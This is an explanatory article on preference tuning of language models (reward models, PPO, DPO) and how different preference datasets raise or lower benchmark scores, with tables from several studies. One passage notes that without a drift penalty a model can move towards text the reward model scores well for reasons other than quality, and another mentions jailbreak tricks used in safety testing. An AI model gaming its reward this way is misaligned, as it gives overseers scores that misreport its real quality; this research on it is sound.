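# How preference tuning data and methods change a language model's benchmark scores

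## How a model is preference-tuned and scored

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, marks the better answer in each pair, and adjusts the model until it favours answers like the ones marked better. This happens after the model has learned most of what it knows from a huge body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, says that preference tuning mainly changes a model's style and improves its capabilities less. But style includes how fully a model answers, how closely it follows instructions and what it refuses, all of which affect its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Different collections of pairs move those scores in different directions.

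Most controlled experiments on the subject used models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. These models are small compared with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

### From base model to preference pairs

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text. In Lambert's example, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on top of Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both answers contain the fact, but only Tülu 3's is in a form that a person or an automatic marking script could easily use.

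The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but only on the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Later recipes use around a million prompts.

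A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Unlike SFT data, it gives the model an answer to avoid as well as one to copy. For InstructGPT, hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Many datasets instead take their preference labels from another language model or from votes on sites such as Reddit. The answers may come from people, from other models or from the model being trained, and in the last case the data are called on-policy.

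### The reward model and PPO

The older way to use the pairs starts by training a second model on them. This reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of a next token. For one pair its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the gap between two strengths determines the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.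 If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Only the gap matters, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted which answer a contractor preferred 72.4% of the time for contractors whose labels were in the training data, and 69.6% of the time for other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about as often.

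Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. It pursues the objective

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from a collection $D$ and the model's own answers to them. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, which is normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the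 model's own answers, and it equals zero when the two models agree exactly. Beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty for drift, so lowering it lets the model move further from the reference model to increase reward.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can move towards text that scores well for reasons other than quality, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

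*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of the PPO training loop in detail. The model writes an answer, and the reward model gives the whole answer a score. The algorithm assigns that score to the last token and subtracts from every token its own share of the drift penalty. A separate value model estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. The algorithm then makes tokens more likely if they lead to more reward than estimated and less likely if they lead to less. It also limits each update so that one batch of answers doesn't change the model too much. Writing the answers took more than 95% of the training time.

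The InstructGPT experiments showed that this procedure raised some benchmark scores and lowered others. The tuned models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, except for one version of the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. They scored lower on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. OpenAI's researchers called this drop an "alignment tax" and reversed much of it by mixing some of the original next-token training into the tuning.

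### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the PPO objective, namely that its ideal solution has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it adds up a term for every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

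$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward-model loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_c - \log \rho_r]\big)$$

Here $\rho_c$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it, and $\rho_r$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The other symbols keep their earlier meaning. The margin is everything inside the round brackets, including beta.

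Take a single pair, with beta at 0.1, the usual setting in the original DPO experiments. At the start the model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Some way into training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2, which makes that answer about 7.4 times as likely as before. The log-probability of the rejected answer has fallen by 3, to about a twentieth of its old likelihood. The margin is now

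$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5$$

and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622, or about 0.474. The pair also pulls less hard on the model than it did. The size of each update depends on one minus that 0.622, so the weight of this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.378, and training turns towards pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising chosen answers and lowering rejected ones without any such weighting, the model's summaries broke down into one word repeated over and over.

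The loss depends heavily on beta. Ivison and colleagues settled on 0.01 for their DPO runs. At that value, the same shifts in probability give a margin of only 0.05 and a loss of 0.668, so the model has to move ten times as far from the reference model, in log-probability, to reduce the loss to 0.474.

The loss depends only on the size of the margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 6, the loss is still 0.474, even though the model has become less likely to write either answer. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, and safety can worsen while the loss falls.

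### One stage among several

As of 2026, developers usually add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, and a program rewards it if the result is right, so this step needs no preference pairs. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then only some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, developers instead ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and used preference-based reward models only in the last stage, alongside more checkable problems. Lambert reports that some newer recipes train a group of specialist models and then distil them into one. A finished model's mathematics score reflects all these steps, so the score alone does not show how much preference tuning contributed.

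### The tests and how they are marked

Some benchmarks have an answer key. One is MMLU, a knowledge test introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to college chemistry, taken from practice exams and similar material. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100; the answer is 76, option B. In the original procedure, a script compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's choice, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. Random guessing would score about 25%.

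GSM8K tests mathematics with school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets. The model writes out its working, but only the final number has to match the answer key, so a reply with faulty reasoning still earns full marks if its answer is 6. Ivison and colleagues, whose results appear in later sections, take the last number in the reply as the answer. They average GSM8K with Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, into one reasoning score.

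HumanEval scores code by running it, since a problem can have many correct solutions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its programming problems by hand. A problem might ask for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A solution counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and check the outputs. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a model's pass@10 score is generally higher than its pass@1 score. The tests can also pass incorrect code. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added many more tests to create a stricter version, HumanEval+, and almost every model's score fell.

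IFEval, a test of instruction following, also needs no judge. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as to write more than 400 words. Ivison and colleagues pass a reply only if it follows every such instruction in the prompt.

Most of the remaining tests use another model to mark the answers. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A typical question is what happens to a person who swallows watermelon seeds, and the correct answer is nothing much. Ivison and colleagues let the model answer freely and trained two language-model classifiers to mark the replies, one for truth and one for informativeness. A reply must pass both, because otherwise a model could get full marks by declining to comment. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, which a script can mark from an answer key.

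AlpacaEval gives the model open-ended requests, such as naming famous actors who began on Broadway. A judge model, typically GPT-4, compares each reply with a fixed rival model's reply to the same request. The score, called the win rate, is the share of comparisons the model wins. AlpacaEval 2 adds a correction for reply length.

Safety tests differ in what they count as failure. In ToxiGen, the model continues hateful text about a group, such as a series of hostile sentences about women, and the score is the percentage of continuations that a classifier labels toxic. XSTest measures both failure to refuse unsafe prompts and refusal of safe ones. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Ivison and colleagues use GPT-4 to identify refusals and report an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were warranted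 with the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused, so a model that refuses everything loses points for refusing safe prompts.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, that draw a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. A model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, though some studies only search the reply for stock refusal phrases. Researchers choose their own prompts and often add tricks to get past a model's training, so two attack success rates are comparable only if the prompts and the judge were the same.

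### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a score to an ingredient is the change in that score, in percentage points, when a researcher changes only that ingredient. For example, in a study of fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test. When they trained it to give the final answer with no working, it solved 5.2%. The sensitivity of the GSM8K score to including the working was 15.4 points for that model and training set.

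Holding everything else fixed is difficult because preference datasets vary widely in size, so exchanging one for another usually changes the amount of training too. When Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO across several datasets, they used the same pairs for both methods and cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples each. One dataset had only 20,465 examples, so it stayed smaller than the others.

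## Same model, different preference datasets

To measure the effect of preference data, researchers tune copies of one model on different datasets using the same training procedure. Two such studies cover enough datasets and tests to show a pattern. In both, knowledge scores generally changed little, while truthfulness, coding and instruction following moved much more, in one case by almost 15 points. The later study also found that a dataset can raise a score on one model and lower it on another.

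### Fourteen datasets on Tülu 2

In June 2024 Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute for AI had made by applying SFT to Meta's Llama 2. They tuned a separate copy with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, making three passes through each dataset, and tested every copy on the same 11 benchmarks.

The datasets come from very different sources. SHP-2 and StackExchange derive their pairs from votes on Reddit and on question-and-answer sites. For Chatbot Arena, website visitors compared answers from two models. PRM800k pairs a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. People judged the answers in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer, while language models supplied the data for Nectar, Orca Pairs and Capybara. AlpacaFarm comes in one version with human labels and one with labels from GPT-4. UltraFeedback, which contains answers from 17 models with scores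 from GPT-4, also comes in two versions. One picks the chosen answer by GPT-4's overall score, and the "fine-grained" version picks it by the average of GPT-4's scores for separate qualities such as helpfulness.

In the table below, knowledge is the MMLU score and reasoning is the average of GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard. Coding is the average pass@10 score on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar programming test. Instruction following is the average of IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval.

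| Dataset | Pairs | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2 after SFT) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 55.4 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 45.6 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 |
| PRM800k | 6,949 | 55.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 43.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
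| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 55.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 44.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 45.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 46.3 |
| Capybara | 7,563 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 46.1 |
| Orca Pairs | 12,859 | 55.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 46.2 |
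| Nectar | 180,099 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 47.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | 60,908 | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 60,908 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

No dataset moved the knowledge score by more than 0.7 points from its starting value. The earlier SFT had raised it by 3.4 points, from 52.0 for Llama 2. Ivison and colleagues conclude that public preference data improve chat abilities and style but do little to teach a model new facts. MMLU's multiple-choice format may also help keep the score stable, since a fuller or better organised answer earns no extra marks.

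Truthfulness varied most, from 54.7 to 69.3, and 12 of the 14 datasets raised it. The researchers used a version of UltraFeedback without the prompts it originally took from the TruthfulQA benchmark, which could have made its high score meaningless. When they tuned the model on 811 pairs built only from TruthfulQA prompts, it scored 55.7 for truthfulness, slightly below its starting point.

Instruction following rose with every dataset except PRM800k. The two versions of UltraFeedback gave the largest gains, but part of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and is also the usual judge in AlpacaEval.

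Seven datasets raised the coding score, none by more than 1.5 points, and seven lowered it, by as much as 7.4. The largest drop came from Chatbot Arena 2024, which raised instruction following by 6.5 points. The 2023 collection from the same website produced almost the same scores for knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but its coding score was 8.2 points higher. A dataset's source is therefore not enough to predict its effects.

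Reasoning scores ranged from 46.0 to 50.9. PRM800k, the only dataset made entirely of mathematics, raised the score by 1.9 points, less than either Chatbot Arena collection did.

### Five datasets on Llama and Qwen

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on newer models. They fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, on the same SFT data, then used DPO to tune copies of each on five open preference datasets. Because the SFT data and DPO settings were the same, differences between the Llama and Qwen results point to the base model.

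The largest dataset, TuluDPO, has 272,898 pairs from many sources, including UltraFeedback. ORPO, named after another training method, is a mixture of 44,218 pairs. UltraFeedback appears again, as does HelpSteer in its second version, HelpSteer2. Code-Preference-Pairs has more than 55,000 programming examples, each pairing a working program that has explanatory comments with a version that has deliberately inserted bugs.

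Each run made one pass through its dataset with a variant of DPO that divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Beta was 5. For a 500-token answer, the division makes this equivalent to 0.01, the value used for Tülu 2.

The overall average in the next table covers 14 benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, following the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking), so their TruthfulQA scores are not on the same scale as the truthfulness scores for Tülu 2.

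| Dataset | Average, Llama | Average, Qwen | IFEval, Llama | IFEval, Qwen | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 50.09 | 56.55 | 72.45 | 68.06 | 46.84 | 51.64 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 | 80.35 | 78.04 | 56.78 | 54.46 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 | 71.65 | 73.02 | 52.26 | 53.53 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 | 71.59 | 75.74 | 50.26 | 53.95 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 57.02 | 73.93 | 70.16 | 47.43 | 52.27 |
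| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 | 69.90 | 71.05 | 56.15 | 52.10 |

Every dataset raised the overall average score of both models, and TuluDPO raised it most. Knowledge scores again changed little. MMLU stayed within 1.2 points of its starting value in nine of the ten runs and fell 2.3 points in the other, when Llama was trained on Code-Preference-Pairs.

Preference tuning changed math scores more than the results for Tülu 2 would suggest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, TuluDPO raised Llama's score from 12.1 to 22.7 and Qwen's from 36.2 to 43.1. On GSM8K, ORPO produced the largest gains, about 6 points for each model. Math makes up 29% of ORPO, the highest share among the four general datasets. The 2024 finding that preference data barely help reasoning therefore seems to apply to Llama 2 and the datasets of that time, not to preference tuning in general.

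The same dataset can affect two base models differently. UltraFeedback raised Qwen's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by 7.7 points and lowered Llama's by 0.9. All five datasets raised Qwen's IFEval score, while three of them lowered Llama's. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points and Qwen's by only 0.5.

### One dataset on eight models

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Code-Preference-Pairs is the most instructive dataset because its content is narrow. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost on four tests after tuning on that dataset. The HumanEval figures are changes in pass@1. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice school science questions. In WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the model works out which person or thing a sentence refers to.

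| Model | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.8 | −9.9 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +11.9 | +0.3 | −2.7 | +3.0 |
| Apertus-8B | +11.0 | −5.0 | −6.1 | +1.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +9.9 | −2.8 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | +14.9 | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.1 |
| Instella-3B | +7.7 | −1.4 | −5.4 | −2.0 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | +1.2 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −7.8 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +12.7 | +0.3 | −1.3 | +2.8 |

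Tuning on code improved coding scores on all eight models. The gain was at least 7.7 points on every model except SmolLM-2-1.7B, which could solve almost none of the problems before tuning. WinoGrande scores fell on all eight models. ARC-Challenge scores fell on six, and Llama's drop, from 54.95 to 45.05, was twice the next largest. IFEval scores rose on four models and fell on four. So a developer could predict with some confidence that these pairs would improve coding, but would have to test the particular model to learn which other scores would fall and by how much.

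Some of the variation comes from how much room a model has to improve. Llama began with a much lower MATH score than Qwen and gained more from TuluDPO. This doesn't explain the ARC-Challenge result, where Llama also began lower but lost ten points while Qwen lost none. The six additional models also differ in their SFT data and in their DPO settings, which each model's own developers chose.

TuluDPO had the best average of the five datasets on all eight models, but the size of its effect varied widely. On SmolLM-2-1.7B, it raised IFEval by 1.4 points and GSM8K by 2.0, while on OLMo-2-1B it raised them by 12.1 and 13.2. It is unclear which dataset came second on the six additional models, because the paper's summary table and detailed tables rank the averages for ORPO and UltraFeedback in opposite order.

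Ivison and colleagues also found that the effect of the same preference data depended on the base model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same SFT data as Tülu 2, then tuned it with DPO on fine-grained UltraFeedback. Truthfulness rose by 12.2 points, close to the 12.7-point gain on the Llama 2 version, and instruction following rose by 7.8 points, compared with 8.6 on Llama 2. But reasoning fell from 58.6 to 56.2, whereas the same preference pairs had raised it from 47.8 to 50.9 on Llama 2. Coding fell by 0.8 points, but had risen by 0.8 on Llama 2.

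### Opposite movements in one average

Developers and leaderboards often summarize a model with one average score. Gains on some benchmarks can cancel out losses on others, so a dataset that changes a model a great deal can appear to have no effect.

With Code-Preference-Pairs, Llama's average over 14 tests barely changed, from 50.09 to 50.16, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Six scores rose by a total of 34.1 points and eight fell by a total of 33.1. HelpSteer2 also left the average almost unchanged, at 50.44, but most of the individual scores hardly moved either. Ignoring direction, the average change per test was 4.8 points with Code-Preference-Pairs and 0.9 with HelpSteer2.

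An average can rise or fall depending on which tests it includes. HumanEval and HumanEval+ use the same programming problems, and both are among the 14 tests in the average. Without those two tests, Code-Preference-Pairs would have lowered Llama's average by 1.6 points.

In the Tülu 2 results, the models trained on SHP-2 and Chatbot Arena 2024 both average 50.24 across the five columns of the table above, leaving out safety (which the Chatbot Arena data lowered sharply). The SHP-2 model is 5.5 points better on truthfulness and 2.6 on coding, while the Chatbot Arena model is 5.1 points better on instruction following and 2.7 on reasoning. Someone who wants a model to answer factual questions should therefore choose differently from someone who wants one to follow detailed instructions, but the average doesn't show this.

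A narrower experiment found a larger difference between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using eight random seeds. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at pulling three facts out of a passage, 3.52 points at writing a structured request to a software tool, and 30 points at sorting questions into five categories. The mean loss, about 11 points, is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. Most of the chosen answers in the training pairs were long analyses, while the sorting task calls for only a label. Yuan suggests this mismatch as a possible cause but did not test it. The training changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters and used artificial pairs, so ordinary preference tuning may not produce a drop of the same size.

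### Differences in size and settings

In both main comparisons, the datasets differed in size as well as content. The datasets for Tülu 2 ranged from 6,949 pairs to 500,000. When Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange to 60,908 pairs, the truthfulness score of the model trained on it dropped from 67.4 to 56.2, about the same as before preference tuning. In the comparison on Llama and Qwen, one pass through TuluDPO updated the model about 2,130 times, and one pass through HelpSteer2 about 83 times, so HelpSteer2's small effects may partly reflect how little training it provided. Cutting every dataset to the same size would not fully solve the problem, because *Olmo 3* (2025) reported that the best amount of preference data differs between tasks.

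Fixed training settings can also favour one dataset. Ivison and colleagues chose their learning rate and beta in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and UltraFeedback then came first. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen with settings from the Tülu 3 project, which had also assembled TuluDPO. TuluDPO still came first on the six models trained with settings from elsewhere, so its lead probably doesn't depend on the Tülu 3 settings.

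A more tightly controlled experiment suggests that a preference dataset's content matters even when the amount of training is equal. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset and replaced the answers. The original answers came from many models, and a judge model had ranked them. The replacements came from two models, and the larger model's answer was always marked as chosen. Every run had 1,000 updates of 128 pairs, and the researchers searched for suitable settings instead of fixing them in advance.

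On OLMo2-1B, the original data raised the average score on four tests by 4.80 points, with gains of 7.79 on IFEval and 6.29 on GSM8K. The two-model data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several model pairs. On six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the original data raised the average for all six, whereas answers from one fixed pair of Qwen3 models lowered it for three. Curci and colleagues attribute the gap to stylistic differences between the two answer-writing models that are unrelated to answer quality.

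Some changes in the data barely affect benchmark scores. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) mixed opinions in the tuning data in eleven different proportions. General task scores changed little for most models, particularly on six tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval sometimes changed more, mostly after SFT, but in no consistent direction.

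All the models in these comparisons are small, with at most 13 billion parameters. The two main studies also stopped after DPO. A later stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could shrink or enlarge some of these differences in mathematics and coding.

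## Which properties of the preference pairs matter

Preference datasets differ in how good the answers are, how far apart the two answers in a pair are, how often the labels are wrong, and how many pairs there are. To separate the effects of these properties on benchmark scores, researchers build datasets that differ in one property and keep the others as similar as they can. The experiments below used DPO on models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

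### Chosen and rejected answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the quality of the chosen answer matters more than that of the rejected one. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 8B before preference tuning, and gathered five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They scored the answers with a reward model and ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one set of runs they always chose the best answer and varied the rejected one, and in the other they always rejected the worst answer and varied the chosen one. Each score in the table is an average over three random seeds.

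| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
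| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Replacing the best chosen answers with low-scoring ones lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points. Replacing the worst rejected answers with high-scoring ones lowered it by only 2.9 points, although this was the larger change in reward score. The difference was much smaller on the other tests. TruthfulQA scores fell by 6.1 points in the first case and 3.5 in the second, and neither change lowered IFEval or GSM8K scores by more than 1.4 points.

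Improving the chosen answer also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected answer, so this design doesn't fully separate the effects of quality and gap. A second experiment varied them separately. Improving the chosen answers while holding the average gap at about 3.5 reward points raised AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 33.0 and IFEval from 73.8 to 76.9. Widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 points with the same chosen answers raised AlpacaEval 2 only from 28.4 to 29.2.

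Pan and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the probability that answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer in the data, $\pi_r$ is the probability that it appears as the rejected one, and $\propto$ means that the results have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The formula assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent and that training reaches the minimum, which real training doesn't.

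The mix of wrong answers and gibberish among the rejected answers matters little as long as the chosen answers contain hardly any of either. Suppose beta is 1 and the reference model gives good answers 40% of the time, wrong ones 40% and gibberish 20%. If the chosen answers are 98% good, 1% wrong and 1% gibberish, and the rejected answers are 20% good, 70% wrong and 10% gibberish, the tuned model gives good answers 98.7% of the time. Swapping the shares of wrong answers and gibberish among the rejected answers lowers this only to 97.9%. But if the chosen answers are 60% good, 30% wrong and 10% gibberish, and the rejected answers have their original mix, the tuned model gives good answers only 76% of the time.

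The rejected answers contribute almost nothing when the model in training writes them itself and the chosen answers stay fixed. The DPO update is then approximately the same as an SFT update on the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods using the best UltraFeedback answers as the chosen ones. The model scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with this form of DPO and 35.8 with SFT, and the other four scores differed by less than a point. Ordinary DPO with the worst answers as the rejected ones scored about 3 points higher than either on IFEval and at least 4 points higher on TruthfulQA, so the rejected answers did contribute in that setting.

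A small share of on-policy data also helped on some tests. When the model being tuned supplied an answer for 10% of the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. With weaker chosen answers, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was at most 2 points.

The scores also depend on where the prompts and answers come from. On 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations written by volunteers, improving the quality of the chosen answers again raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, from 15.2 to 20.9. But every combination of chosen and rejected answers lowered the IFEval score, from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7.

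### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a dataset of weak answers can work very well, although the results above suggest it would be of little use. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when it could already write something better than both.

A small experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct demonstrates the effect. Before training, the model's answers had an average of 5.9 bold section headings. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised the average to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data, because the model learned to use more headings. It turned almost every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed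 lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs where both answers had three headings left it at 6.1.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Pan and colleagues started from. In the original Tülu 3 preference data, many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, write the answers, and GPT-4o scores them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, with no judge comparing the answers. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks.

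| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after tuning | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

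The best of the weak datasets matched the original data. Even answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 11.4 points below the starting model, improved the starting model by 2.1 points. The same recipe matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo-2-7B, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

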